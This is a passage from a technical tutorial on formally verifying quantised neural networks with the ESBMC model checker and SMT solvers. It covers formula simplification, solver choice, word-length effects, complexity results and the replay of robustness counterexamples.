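not (a2 <= 2 and b1 <= 5 and f1 <= 4)
```

The ranges also show that all three comparisons are true for every input, so the last line reduces to "not true" and the assertion holds without any search. If the programmer had asserted a ≤ 1 instead of a ≤ 2, the ranges would leave one comparison undecided, and the formula would shrink to a1, a2 and the line a2 > 1. The solver would then return x = 1 and y = 0.

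A fully simplified program can confuse a user who wants to inspect the formula. ESBMC's *SMT Formula Generation*, a page of the tool's documentation, warns that the output may be empty for a trivially safe program, and gives a command that writes the unsimplified formula to a file:

```
esbmc file.c --smtlib --smt-formula-only --output formula.smt2 \
      --unwind 1 --no-simplify
```

For code with loops, the number after `--unwind` has to match their number of iterations. The file is usually larger than one would expect from the source code, because ESBMC also models memory addresses and the lifetimes of objects.

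### Constants and redundant variables

Constant folding replaces an operation on known numbers with its result, and constant propagation carries that result to later expressions. If y is fixed at 0 in the example, the three sums become 2x, x and 3x. Two further techniques date from the tool's early years. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* describes forward substitution, in which the checker reuses an expression that the program computes twice with unchanged operands. *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* (2009) adds a technique that removes variables whose value follows directly from others. In the example, the checker can remove f1 by writing 3x₁ + y₁ in its place.

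A designer can fold some constants before the checker runs. Batch normalisation, a common layer type, shifts and scales a neuron's value using a mean and a variance that are fixed after training. Its formula contains a square root, but only of a constant, so *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025), which applies ESBMC to networks that process graphs, rewrites each such layer as one multiplication and one addition. The two versions can round differently, so the device should also run the rewritten layer.

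### Slicing

Slicing removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property. ESBMC deletes everything after the last assertion, as well as assignments to variables that the assertions do not directly or indirectly depend on.

Suppose the programmer asserts only f ≤ 4 in the example. The neurons a and b then play no role, and before any other simplification the formula is:

```
f1 = 3*x1 + y1
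f2 = (if f1 < 0 then 0 else f1)
f2 > 4
```

The example makes slicing look more powerful than it usually is for neural networks. Here f reads the inputs directly, whereas each output of an ordinary feed-forward network depends on every neuron in the layers before it. The slicer can therefore remove only last-layer neurons whose scores the property does not mention. In the vowel network, a property that compares two of the five scores would let the slicer remove three neurons and their 15 parameters, out of 329 in total. A robustness property compares all five scores, so the slicer can remove nothing.

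Slicing is safe only if the slicer recognises every dependency. Diffblue's *CProver manual* reports that CBMC's `--full-slice` option appears to cause false counterexamples, because the slicer can remove a function body that assigns a value the program still needs. This error is less likely in ESBMC, which slices the single-assignment form, where each dependency is explicit.

### Reordering a long sum

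A neuron with eight inputs adds up eight products p₁ to p₈. A loop adds them from left to right, but the checker can also split the sum into halves, and each half into halves again:

```
left to right:   ((((((p1 + p2) + p3) + p4) + p5) + p6) + p7) + p8
balanced:        ((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))
```

Both versions need seven additions. The difference is the depth, meaning the largest number of additions between a product and the result, which is seven in the first version and three in the second. For n products, both orders take n − 1 additions, and balancing reduces the depth from n − 1 to about log₂ n:

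| Products | Additions | Depth, left to right | Depth, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 25 | 24 | 24 | 5 |
| 784 | 783 | 783 | 10 |

Sena and colleagues write that balancing makes the formula smaller. Their eight-input example saves one addition, but only because the loop version starts by adding the first product to zero, and constant folding would remove that addition anyway.

The shallower tree probably helps because a change in one product affects fewer intermediate results. Changing p₁ can alter all seven sums in the chain of eight but only three in the tree, so the solver has a shorter path from a guess about an input to a contradiction at the output. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner report that balancing cut the median time from 3 hours 25 minutes to 18 minutes on a 6-bit network with 784 inputs.

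Whether the reordered formula still describes the same program depends on the arithmetic. With four terms, the results are:

| Arithmetic | Terms | Left to right | Balanced | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format (2, 2), wrap-around | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format (2, 2), saturation | 1.5, 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 32-bit floating point | 16,777,216, 1, 1, 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,218 | 16,777,219 |

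Once the program has rounded the products, it can add them in any order and get the same result if the integer addition wraps around on overflow or has enough bits to prevent it.

With saturation or floating-point numbers, a reordered formula describes a different program, so a proof from it is not bit-precise for the original code, even if the formula models each addition exactly. A checker must therefore keep such sums in the program's order. A designer who wants the shallower form can write the balanced sum into the C code and run that code on the device, so that the formula and the program add in the same order.

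The 2021 experiments used wrap-around fixed-point arithmetic, so reordering could not change their verdicts. Sena and colleagues also present the method as suitable for floating-point networks, and conclude that the method's performance does not depend on the order of operations. That conclusion would need a separate test for floating point, where reordering can change the function being computed.

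### Incremental solving

Normally a solver receives one formula, answers, and discards everything it has learned. Incremental solving keeps it running between related questions. The solver manages its assertions as a stack. "Push" marks the current height, and "pop" removes everything added since the last mark. For the second neuron of the example, the dialogue with the solver looks like this:

```
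assert   b1 = x1 + 4*y1
push
assert   b1 < 0
check              (unsatisfiable, so the ReLU can go)
pop
```

During its search, a solver records lemmas, which are facts that follow from the formula. Here it derives that b1 is never negative. This lemma follows from the first line alone, so it remains valid after the pop and can shorten later checks.

ESBMC can use this technique while building the formula. It uses the solver to check whether each guard can be true and whether it can be false, and removes the if-then-else when only one value is possible. The guard a1 < 0 can be either, so the if-then-else for this ReLU stays. The three neurons need up to six checks before verification starts.

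### One switch at a time

Sena and colleagues measured these techniques on their standard iris and vowel runs. The reference configuration used simplification, slicing and constant propagation, but not incremental solving. Each experiment changed one setting:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Expression simplification off | no property finished within 128 GB of memory |
| Slicing off | slightly slower, mainly in short runs |
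| Constant propagation off | no difference |
| Incremental solving on | no improvement |
| Source code with balanced instead of sequential sums | nearly the same times, one counterexample lost |

The first result is the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. The option `--no-simplify` switches off many rules at once, and according to the study it also disables constant propagation and makes the checker unroll loops all the way to the bound. The study's standard command sets no bound. If the code contained loops, the checker might have kept unrolling them until memory ran out, which would be little evidence of how hard the formula was. However, disabling constant propagation alone should have caused the same problem with loop counters, and those runs finished normally. The test programs therefore probably had no loops, in which case the rules themselves made the difference, though it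 is unclear which ones.

According to the study, slicing helped little because most neurons contribute to the output. It should help more with properties that involve only some outputs, and with pruned networks, where many weights are zero and neurons may no longer be connected to a given output.

Constant propagation had no effect because a robustness property lets every input vary. It would help if an attacker could alter only part of an image. If only three of the 25 pixels in a vowel image may vary, 220 of the 250 products in the first layer, which has ten neurons, become constants. The later layers benefit less, since all ten neurons still depend on the three free pixels. The harness should assign the fixed pixels their values directly. If it instead uses an assume statement with equal lower and upper bounds, constant propagation alone may not recognise the constant, and the checker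 needs interval analysis to find it.

Calling the solver for every guard apparently took more time than removing branches saved. The choice of networks may have contributed, because the iris and vowel networks use lookup tables for tanh and sigmoid and have at most 19 neurons, so there were no ReLUs to remove and few guards overall. A ReLU network in which bounds decide most neurons would be a fairer test, although interval analysis can often decide the same guards without a solver.

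In the last experiment, both versions of the source code proved the same 94 properties. The sequential version found 62 counterexamples and the balanced version found 61, with one time-out. The study attributes this similarity to ESBMC reordering sums itself, so that the solver receives similar formulas either way. Sena and colleagues call this reordering crucial, but their ablation tests it only by turning off all simplification, which removes many other steps too. The difference may also be small because the sums are short. The longest has 25 products and most have between four and ten, so balancing removes far less depth than it would in a network with 784 inputs.

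### Reusing lemmas across properties

Sena and colleagues suspected that incremental solving would help when checking a whole set of properties, but left this for later work. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, using Marabou, a verifier that works with real numbers. Marabou splits a problem by fixing individual ReLUs as on or off. When it finds a combination of these states that no permitted input can produce, the new method stores this conflict for later queries on the same network.

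A stored conflict remains valid for a later query if that query's input region and region of unwanted outputs both lie within the earlier ones. A combination that is impossible in one box is also impossible in any smaller box inside it, but it may be possible in a larger box. A query can therefore inherit conflicts only from boxes that contain its own.

Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the largest safe box around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and increased the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185. In a second task, where the verifier split difficult input regions in half until it could solve each part, reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. In a third task, finding the smallest set of pixels that determines a prediction, reuse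 hardly changed the final results.

These gains are modest and come from a solver that works with real numbers. The same reasoning applies to bit-vectors, but only within one word length, because changing the number format produces a different network with different impossible combinations.

When boxes are nested around the same centre, a proof for one box covers every smaller box, and a counterexample in one box is also a counterexample in every larger box. A binary search over the nine boxes around each iris species therefore needs at most four checks. This reduces the 27 iris properties at each word length to at most 12 checks, without changing the solver.

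### Three encodings for larger quantised networks

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) also shrinks the formula before solving, but generates it directly from the network instead of from C code. It starts from the balanced encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues. In the arithmetic it models, a neuron adds exact products, rounds the total once, and clamps the result between 0 and 2^N − 1. An interval analysis of this rounded arithmetic gives bounds for each neuron.

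**Dead branches.** Clamping requires two comparisons, one with 0 and one with the maximum. The bounds often make one or both unnecessary. With a maximum of 15:

| Interval before clamping | Encoding |
|---|---|
| −9 to −2 | 0 |
| 20 to 31 | 15 |
| 3 to 12 | x |
| −4 to 9 | max(0, x) |
| 6 to 40 | min(15, x) |
| −4 to 40 | max(0, min(15, x)) |

The paper appears to swap the two bounds in the condition for leaving x unchanged. As printed, the condition would apply to every interval not already reduced to a constant, including −4 to 40, and the encoding would lose all its clamping. An implementation should require a lower bound of at least 0 and an upper bound of at most 2^N − 1.

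**Minimum bit widths.** A sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs up to 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. For 6-bit numbers and 784 inputs, this rounds up to 23 bits. If the interval analysis shows that the sum stays between −300 and 500, ten bits are enough, and the formula needs no variables for the other 13.

**Redundant multiplications.** The network multiplies a neuron's value by a separate weight for each neuron in the next layer, but with few bits these weights often repeat or differ only by a power-of-two factor. Once the formula contains 3x, −3x needs only a sign change and 6x only a left shift by one bit. Ignoring its sign, every non-zero 6-bit weight is a power of two multiplied by an odd number below 32. There are only 16 such odd numbers, so the 64 weights attached to one input pixel in the test network must share many products. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) goes further and replaces each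 multiplication by a constant with shifts and additions, so that 6x becomes 4x + 2x.

Sharing products in this way requires exact products. If a program truncates each product to sixty-fourths, as `fxp_mult` does, the encoding can share a product only before truncation, because sharing it afterwards can change the result. For example, with x = 11 units and a weight of 3 units, the product is 33/64 of a unit, which truncates to 0, and doubling it still gives 0. With a weight of 6 units, the product is 66/64 of a unit, which truncates to 1.

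### How large the speed-up was

Henzinger and colleagues tested robustness on two image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). The 6-bit network had 784 inputs, layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons, and 52,650 parameters, about 160 times as many as the vowel network. All runs used Boolector, an SMT solver for bit-vectors, which passes the hard part of the work to a SAT solver. The older encoding ran with two different SAT solvers, Lingeling and CaDiCaL, and the new one only with CaDiCaL:

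| | Older encoding, Lingeling | Older encoding, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, solved out of 391 | 63 | 115 | 318 |
| MNIST, median time | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |
| MNIST, mean time | 18,789 s | 3,931 s | 90 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, solved out of 264 | 2 | 52 | 194 |
| Fashion-MNIST, median time | 6,927 s | 3,105 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean time | 6,927 s | 3,474 s | 49 s |

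The claimed speed-up of three orders of magnitude compares medians and includes the change of SAT solver. On MNIST, the medians are 8,803 and 5, a ratio of about 1,760. When both sides use CaDiCaL, the ratio of medians is about 560 and the ratio of means is about 44.

These times cover only the runs that finished, so each column describes a different set of problems. The older encoding solved mostly easy cases with the smallest permitted change to the image, while the new encoding's times include many harder ones. A comparison on the same problems could therefore show a larger speed-up. The number of problems solved is a more reliable measure, and at the largest permitted change on MNIST it rose from 1 to 54 out of 97.

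The team also switched off each technique separately on MNIST:

| Configuration | Solved | Total time of finished runs |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| Without sharing products | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| Without minimum bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| Without removing dead branches | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing dead branches. The other two techniques add two or three solved problems each. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these two create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder the quick local search that Boolector tries before its complete method. The encoding solved 88 problems when only the removal of dead branches was off, but 107 without interval analysis, which both dead-branch removal and bit-width reduction require. This fits their explanation and suggests that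 narrower variables may have made the search harder when the dead branches were still present.

A C code generator can adopt the most valuable of the three techniques without changing the model checker. It computes each neuron's range in the device's arithmetic, adds an assertion to check that range, and writes out only the clamp comparisons whose results the range doesn't determine.

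## Choosing the solver and the word length, and how hard the problem is

After slicing and simplification, the remaining formula goes to an SMT solver. For quantised networks this is nearly always a bit-vector solver, which works mainly by turning the formula into a Boolean circuit (bit-blasting) and passing the circuit to a SAT solver. The size of the circuit depends on the kind of arithmetic and the word length.

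### From machine words to circuits

In the circuit, each bit of each variable is a true-or-false variable of its own. Addition works as it does on paper, from right to left with a carry. At each position, a small circuit called a full adder combines two bits with the incoming carry:

```
sum bit      s_i     = a_i xor b_i xor c_i
next carry   c_(i+1) = 1 if at least two of a_i, b_i, c_i are 1
```

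SAT solvers take their input as clauses, which are "or" conditions that must all hold. Each bit position in an addition needs eight clauses for the sum and six for the carry, so adding two 10-bit words takes 140 clauses.

Trained weights are constants, so multiplying by them reduces to shifts and additions. A weight of 23/64 has the stored integer 23, or 10111 in binary, and 23x = 16x + 4x + 2x + x. The shifts add no logic because they only change which bit connects to which adder, so this product takes three additions. Writing it as 16x + 8x − x takes only two operations. If both factors are unknown, the solver cannot skip any bit position, so it needs an "and" for every pair of bits and about twice as many additions.

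These rules give a rough size for one neuron, such as a 25-input neuron in the first layer of the vowel network. If half the bits of each weight are 1, each product takes 3 additions at 8 bits and 15 at 32 bits. To rule out overflow, Giacobbe and colleagues would give the sum 21 bits when the word length is 8 and 69 bits when it is 32.

| | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Full adders for the 25 products | 600 | 12,000 |
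| Full adders for the sum and bias | 525 | 1,725 |
| Full adders in total | 1,125 | 13,725 |
| Clauses | about 16,000 | about 190,000 |

Quadrupling the word length makes the circuit about twelve times as large. A ReLU adds little, since it needs only one selector per bit. The estimate doesn't include the simplifications from the previous section, which can remove much of the circuit before the SAT solver starts.

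### Why floating point costs more

A fixed-point program shifts by a constant l places after a multiplication, whereas floating-point addition involves shifts by unknown amounts. The circuit for floating-point addition compares the two exponents, shifts the smaller number's fraction to line it up with the larger one, adds, finds the leading 1 of the result, shifts again and rounds. A shift of up to 31 places takes five stages, for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places, with a selector for every bit at each stage. With the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit float, the two shifts need about 240 selectors, while the addition of the fractions needs 24 full adders. Infinity, NaN and very small numbers require further cases. Solvers such as Bitwuzla and cvc5 translate all of this into bit-vectors before they start searching.

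*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) gives recent measurements of the difference. MXFP4 is a format in which a block of 4-bit numbers shares one scale. The study checks matching properties of short sums of products in two encodings, one with integers and one with 32-bit floating-point operations:

| Products in the sum | Integers, cvc5 | Floating point, Bitwuzla | Floating point, Z3 | Floating point, cvc5 |
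|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 s | 14 s | 1,251 s | over 1 hour |
| 4 | 0.89 s | 499 s | – | over 1 hour |
| 8 | 4.78 s | at least 69,238 s | – | – |

Bitwuzla needed more than 19 hours for eight products. A neuron should be easier, because a network's weights are fixed, while the scales on both sides of these products are unknown. But the vowel network's first-layer neurons have 25 products each. Using the integer encoding also requires first showing that the integer question is equivalent to the floating-point one, and the times do not include that work.

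For fixed-point networks, that step is easy. *Bit-Precise CHC Satisfiability Using Theory-Modular Reasoning* (2026) sets out the two SMT theories involved. Bit-vectors have bitwise operations and shifts, while integers have only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and remainder. That is enough here. If p is a product in units of 1/4096, truncating it to q sixty-fourths means

```
64*q  <=  p  <  64*q + 64
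```

and wrap-around is a remainder. With constant weights and ReLU activations, everything else is linear or an if-then-else. However, every truncated product adds an integer variable, and a whole network has far more of them than a sum of eight products. The solver comparisons on neural networks described below used bit-vectors, so it remains open whether integers would be faster.

The computation that floating point requires also explains why ESBMC has the option `-fixedbv`. In 2009, *Continuous Verification of Large Embedded Software using SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking* described full floating-point arithmetic as "too heavyweight" and used fixed-point numbers instead. The team saw no false alarms from this in its benchmarks, but the substitution can also hide real errors.

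### A theory for fixed-point numbers

Floating-point numbers have their own SMT theory, but fixed-point formulas usually consist of plain bit-vector operations. In the format (4, 6), multiplication looks like this in SMT-LIB's notation:

```
p        =  (bvmul ((_ sign_extend 10) w) ((_ sign_extend 10) x))
truncate:   ((_ extract 15 6) p)
nearest:    ((_ extract 15 6) (bvadd p (_ bv32 20)))
```

Rounding to nearest adds half a unit, 32/64, before dropping the six surplus bits. Both versions wrap around on overflow, and saturation would need two more comparisons. The formula doesn't record that w has six fractional bits, so if a programmer extracts bits 14 to 5 by mistake, the formula is still well-formed but every product is twice as large as it should be.

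*An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He et al., 2020) proposed a common theory because every verification project had been using its own definitions, which made methods hard to compare and code hard to reuse. In this theory, a variable's type includes its format, so a solver can reject a formula that mixes two formats without a conversion. Operations specify how to round and handle overflow, and the theory defines each one through exact rational arithmetic. The paper gives two ways to solve the resulting formulas, by translating them into bit-vectors or into real arithmetic.

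The theory therefore cannot express anything that bit-vectors cannot. Its advantages are shorter formulas, a fixed meaning for each operation, and the freedom to choose the translation later. Henzinger and colleagues report that quantised networks fit into it very naturally, but that its solvers were reference prototypes, which limited the size of the networks. Sena and colleagues left it out of their comparison with other tools because they found no reliable source code to repeat the experiments.

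### Which solver to use

Sena and colleagues compared four of ESBMC's solvers on their standard iris and vowel runs. Yices was considerably faster than the others across the suite, sometimes by two orders of magnitude. Boolector and Bitwuzla took almost the same time, which is unsurprising because Bitwuzla was developed from Boolector. Z3 failed to finish most runs, so the plots omit it.

A year earlier, Giacobbe and colleagues had found nearly the opposite:

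| | Giacobbe and colleagues, 2020 | Sena and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 784 inputs, 106 neurons | at most 25 inputs, 19 neurons |
| Activation | ReLU with an upper limit | tanh and sigmoid as lookup tables |
| Word length | 6 bits | 8, 16 and 32 bits |
| Boolector | 18 minutes (median) | similar to Bitwuzla |
| Yices | time-out after 16 hours | fastest |
| Z3 | time-out after 16 hours | rarely finished |
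| CVC4 | out of memory | – |

The 18 minutes are for the balanced encoding. CVC4 may have failed partly because 14 solver runs shared 64 GB of memory and a swap file.

Yices probably did so differently because the formulas differed. Giacobbe and colleagues used pure bit-vector formulas (QF_BV in SMT-LIB), while ESBMC's formulas belonged to QF_AUFBV, which adds arrays and functions without a fixed definition. Sena and colleagues suspect that QF_AUFBV suits Yices, which had led that class in SMT-COMP 2020, the annual solver competition. Lookup tables can introduce arrays into the formulas because the entry that the program reads depends on the input. In a ReLU network, once the checker has unrolled the loops, the program reads the weights from known positions, so simplification can remove the arrays. Yices's lead may therefore not carry over to ReLU networks.

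In both studies, the SMT-COMP ranking for the relevant class of formula agreed with the result on neural networks. Giacobbe and colleagues note that their result matches the 2019 ranking for bit-vectors. SMT-COMP is therefore a reasonable guide, provided that the user looks up the class of formula that the model checker produces. The 2019 and 2020 rankings are now out of date, because cvc5, which has a new bit-vector solver, has replaced CVC4, and Bitwuzla has replaced Boolector. In the 2026 MXFP4 experiment, Bitwuzla was about 90 times faster than Z3 on the one floating-point question that both completed.

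With ESBMC, a direct test takes little effort:

```
esbmc network.c --fixedbv --yices
esbmc network.c --fixedbv --bitwuzla
```

A user can run several solvers in parallel on a few typical properties and keep the fastest. The solvers may return different counterexamples for an unsafe property, but if one finds a counterexample and another reports that none exists, then a solver, or ESBMC's translation for it, contains an error.

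### Word length and running time

Longer words mean larger circuits, so verification should take longer. Giacobbe and colleagues measured this on their network of 106 neurons, with Boolector and the balanced encoding:

| Word length | Median time |
|---|---|
| 6 bits | 18 min |
| 7 bits | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 bits | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 bits | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 bits | 8 h 58 min |

Each extra bit multiplied the verification time by about 2.3 on average. For a larger image classifier with 2,238 neurons, the team proved 99 per cent of the tested images robust at 6 bits, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every run timed out.

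Sena and colleagues tested a much wider range of word lengths, from 6 to 32 bits, and found a different pattern. Verification times generally rose up to 15 bits but showed no general trend from 16 bits on. Times stayed almost constant across word lengths for the smallest box around the vowel A and the largest around O. They fluctuated within a limited range for two iris properties, and rose somewhat with word length for two other properties, one from each network. Across all runs, times spanned six orders of magnitude. The median time was partly correlated with word length for the iris network and uncorrelated for the vowel network.

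The rise at short word lengths occurs partly because the shortest formats in the study have no fractional bits, which leaves the iris network with at most 16 different inputs. Each additional fractional bit divides the box more finely, until it holds too many inputs to list.

The lookup tables may explain why the times level off. With a two-decimal table, an activation function returns one of about 1,200 values, however long the words are. Seven fractional bits give steps smaller than 0.01, so further bits rarely change which entry the program reads. Adding the networks' minimum integer parts gives words of 13 bits for the irises and 14 for the vowels, close to where the times level off. In a ReLU network, an extra bit doubles the number of values each neuron can pass on, so the times may not level off in the same way.

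Memory use did not grow steadily with word length either. Of the 650 vowel runs, 25 ran out of memory. Nineteen of these used words of 7 to 12 bits, and none used words longer than 21 bits. Sena and colleagues suspect that the size of the input region and the number of active neurons predict running time better than word length does, but they did not test this.

It would be a mistake to save time by verifying a network with shorter words than the device uses, because the shorter words can make a safe network appear unsafe or an unsafe one appear safe.

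### Finding a violating input is NP-complete

Complexity theory describes how the difficulty of a problem grows with its size in the worst case. Here the question is whether any input in the region H gives an output outside G. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, and most researchers believe that no algorithm solves all cases of them quickly.

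For a quantised network, the short proof is the counterexample. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) explains that one can guess an input, check that it lies in H, run the network, and check that the output lies outside G. The input is short because it has the same word length as the weights, which the problem lists in full. This works whether H and G are described by linear inequalities or bit-vector formulas, since both are quick to check for given values.

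With exact arithmetic, we can't rule out at the start that a violating input has an enormous number of digits. The proof therefore involves guessing which ReLUs are on and which are off, instead of guessing the input. This choice makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly find a violating input or show that none exists for that choice.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one builds logical formulas out of neurons. If p and q are 0 or 1, then:

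```
not p      =  ReLU(1 - p)
p and q    =  ReLU(p + q - 1)
p or q     =  ReLU(p + q) - ReLU(p + q - 1)
```

The formula "(p or q) and not p" from the first section becomes a small network whose output is 1 for p = 0 and q = 1, and 0 for the other three combinations. The property "the output is always below 1" is false exactly because the formula is satisfiable. Additional neurons detect inputs other than 0 and 1. Any method that always verified such networks quickly would also solve every satisfiability problem quickly. The weights are simple values such as 1 and 1/2, which even a coarse format represents exactly, so rounding does not affect the result. The format only needs enough integer bits for the largest sum.

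Sälzer and Lange proved in 2021 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for networks with exact arithmetic, and the 2026 paper proves the same for networks that are already quantised. In this sense, the two problems are equally hard. Proving a network safe means showing that no violation exists, and in general no short proof of this is known.

### Where PSPACE comes from

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every question that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is probably larger. The proof relies on extremely long words.

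The proof starts from a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula with "for every" and "there is" is true. For example, in the statement "for every p there is a q that differs from p", p has two possible values, so the proof uses two-bit words, with one bit for p = 0 and one for p = 1. One part of the network always outputs the word 01, which lists the values of p. The input is another two-bit word, which lists the chosen q for each p. The output condition requires the two words to differ in every position. The input 10 meets this condition, so the statement is true.

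Reversing the order gives "there is a q that differs from every p", which requires the same q in both cases. The network then copies one input bit into both positions, giving 00 or 11. Neither differs from 01 in both positions, so the statement is false.

With k universally quantified variables, the words need 2^k bits. For k = 30 this is 1,073,741,824 bits, a number with only ten digits. A problem description that gives the word length as a number therefore stays short, but a single input fills 128 megabytes, so guessing an input and running the network on it is no longer quick.

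Alsmann and colleagues separate the cases:

| What the problem contains | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, and a fixed-point format to apply | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, and a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class open |

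In the last three rows, the word length is a separate number written in binary.

The new part of the PSPACE result is the upper bound. Adding long numbers on paper requires remembering only the carry. In the same way, an automaton can check a fixed-point network bit by bit from the right, storing only its position, a carry for each neuron, and which ReLUs are on. The size of the carries depends on the weights and the number of inputs, not on the word length, and a position among a billion bits takes only 30 bits to store. Floating-point addition breaks this scheme because lining up two numbers with very different exponents can require remembering a huge number of digits. A constant exponent width limits how far apart the exponents can be. Without such a limit, the best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential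 time.

The NP result for linear conditions with a separate word length has the least detailed proof of the results in the table. The proof uses a limit on the size of solutions from exact linear programs, but does not spell out why that limit still holds when every step is rounded. The results for already quantised networks do not depend on this one.

Verifying the networks studied by Sena and colleagues and by Song and colleagues is NP-complete, just as it is for exact arithmetic. These networks use words of at most 32 bits, so the guess-and-run argument applies. Both groups refer to the PSPACE proof and write that quantisation makes verification computationally harder, but this is wrong for the networks they verify.

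The two theory papers also disagree about the cause. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the network, because bit-vector conditions of this type are only NP-complete on their own. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the bit-vector conditions. The proof in fact needs a word length written in binary, a condition that compares words bit by bit, and a network that produces long constant words that could not be written out in the condition itself. Checking a finished 8-bit network involves at most the last two.

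### What the classes leave out

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers. This holds for the complexity class, but two problems in the same class can take very different times to solve in practice. Once a real-valued verifier has fixed every ReLU, only an easy linear program remains. A quantised network still rounds at every neuron, so an integer problem remains. Henzinger and colleagues similarly observe that a ReLU with an upper limit has three straight pieces in exact arithmetic, but in fixed-point arithmetic it is a staircase whose number of steps doubles with each extra bit.

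The worst-case complexity class also doesn't determine how hard a particular network is to verify. The iris and vowel runs are all instances of the same NP-complete problem, but their times vary hugely.

A small input space can make the problem easy, however complicated the network is. A controller with four 8-bit inputs has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If one run takes a microsecond, a loop can try them all in 72 minutes on a single core, using the device's own code and no solver.

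## Reading a counterexample as an adversarial example

When a property fails, the solver returns input values that describe an image, a flower or a sensor reading that the network handles wrongly. The user's best next step depends on whether the failure also occurs on the device, how small a change to the input can cause it, and whether it comes from the trained weights or from the number format.

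### From the letter A to a violating image

Sena and colleagues follow one case from the trained network to the violating image. They use the vowel network in the format (8, 8). The centre of the input region is the clean 5 × 5 image of the letter A, and each pixel may become up to 80 grey levels lighter or darker. The network's inputs run from 0 to 1, so on a scale of 255 levels the permitted change is about 0.314. In C, the property looks roughly like this:

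```c
const float c = 80.0f / 255;
for (int i = 0; i < 25; i++) {
    x[i] = nondet_float();
    __ESBMC_assume(x[i] >= 0 && x[i] <= 1);
    __ESBMC_assume(x[i] >= a[i] - c && x[i] <= a[i] + c);
}
network(x, y);                    /* scores for A, E, I, O, U */
assert(y[0] > y[1] && y[0] > y[2] && y[0] > y[3] && y[0] > y[4]);
```

The first assumption keeps every pixel between black and white. Without it, the solver could return an image that no camera can record. The format's step of 1/256 is close to one grey level. Even if every pixel of the A is pure black or white, and so can change in only one direction, each pixel can take 81 values, which gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ images.

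ESBMC finds an image that violates the assertion. The trace contains its 25 pixel values, the intermediate results and the five scores. Multiplying the pixel values by 255 and arranging them in five rows reproduces the image. The scores show which vowel ranked above A or tied with it. A tie violates the assertion, but the device may still choose A.

In the study's test suite, 80 is the side length of a box, so each pixel can change by only 40 levels in either direction. The 16-bit vowel network fails in this smaller box too.

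### Replaying the counterexample

The user should first run the image through the deployed code, copying the stored integers from the trace because a decimal with few digits can convert to a different fixed-point value. If the device gives the same wrong answer, the attack works on the device. If it doesn't, the user can compare the two runs layer by layer to find the first operation that the model and the device perform differently. The cause may be a rounding rule, a lookup table that the device does not use, or a fault in the checker.

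Sena and colleagues replayed their counterexamples in MATLAB instead of in the C code, and report that all of them were valid. A MATLAB network with unrounded weights would be the wrong test, because it would reject any counterexample caused only by the device's rounding. The MATLAB version probably did round. ESBMC found a counterexample at 8 bits in the 40 per cent box around *Iris setosa*, but proved the same box safe at every word length from 9 to 32 bits. If an unrounded network had also misclassified that input, the 32-bit network almost certainly would have too.

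### Finding the smallest unsafe change

The checker returns a violating input, which may not be the closest one. To find the smallest unsafe radius, the user can repeat the check in a binary search over radii. This works because the boxes are nested, as they are in the search over the iris boxes.

The two-neuron network from the first section gives a short example. Let the centre be (48, 32) in sixty-fourths and the requirement f ≥ 160/64. The centre itself is safe, and radius 16 is unsafe:

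| Radius checked | Verdict | Smallest unsafe radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | unsafe | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | safe | 5 to 8 |
| 6 | unsafe | 5 or 6 |
| 5 | unsafe | 5 |

Counterexamples can shorten the search. At radius 8, the solver might return (43, 28), where f is 157/64. This input is only five steps from the centre, so the last two checks are unnecessary.

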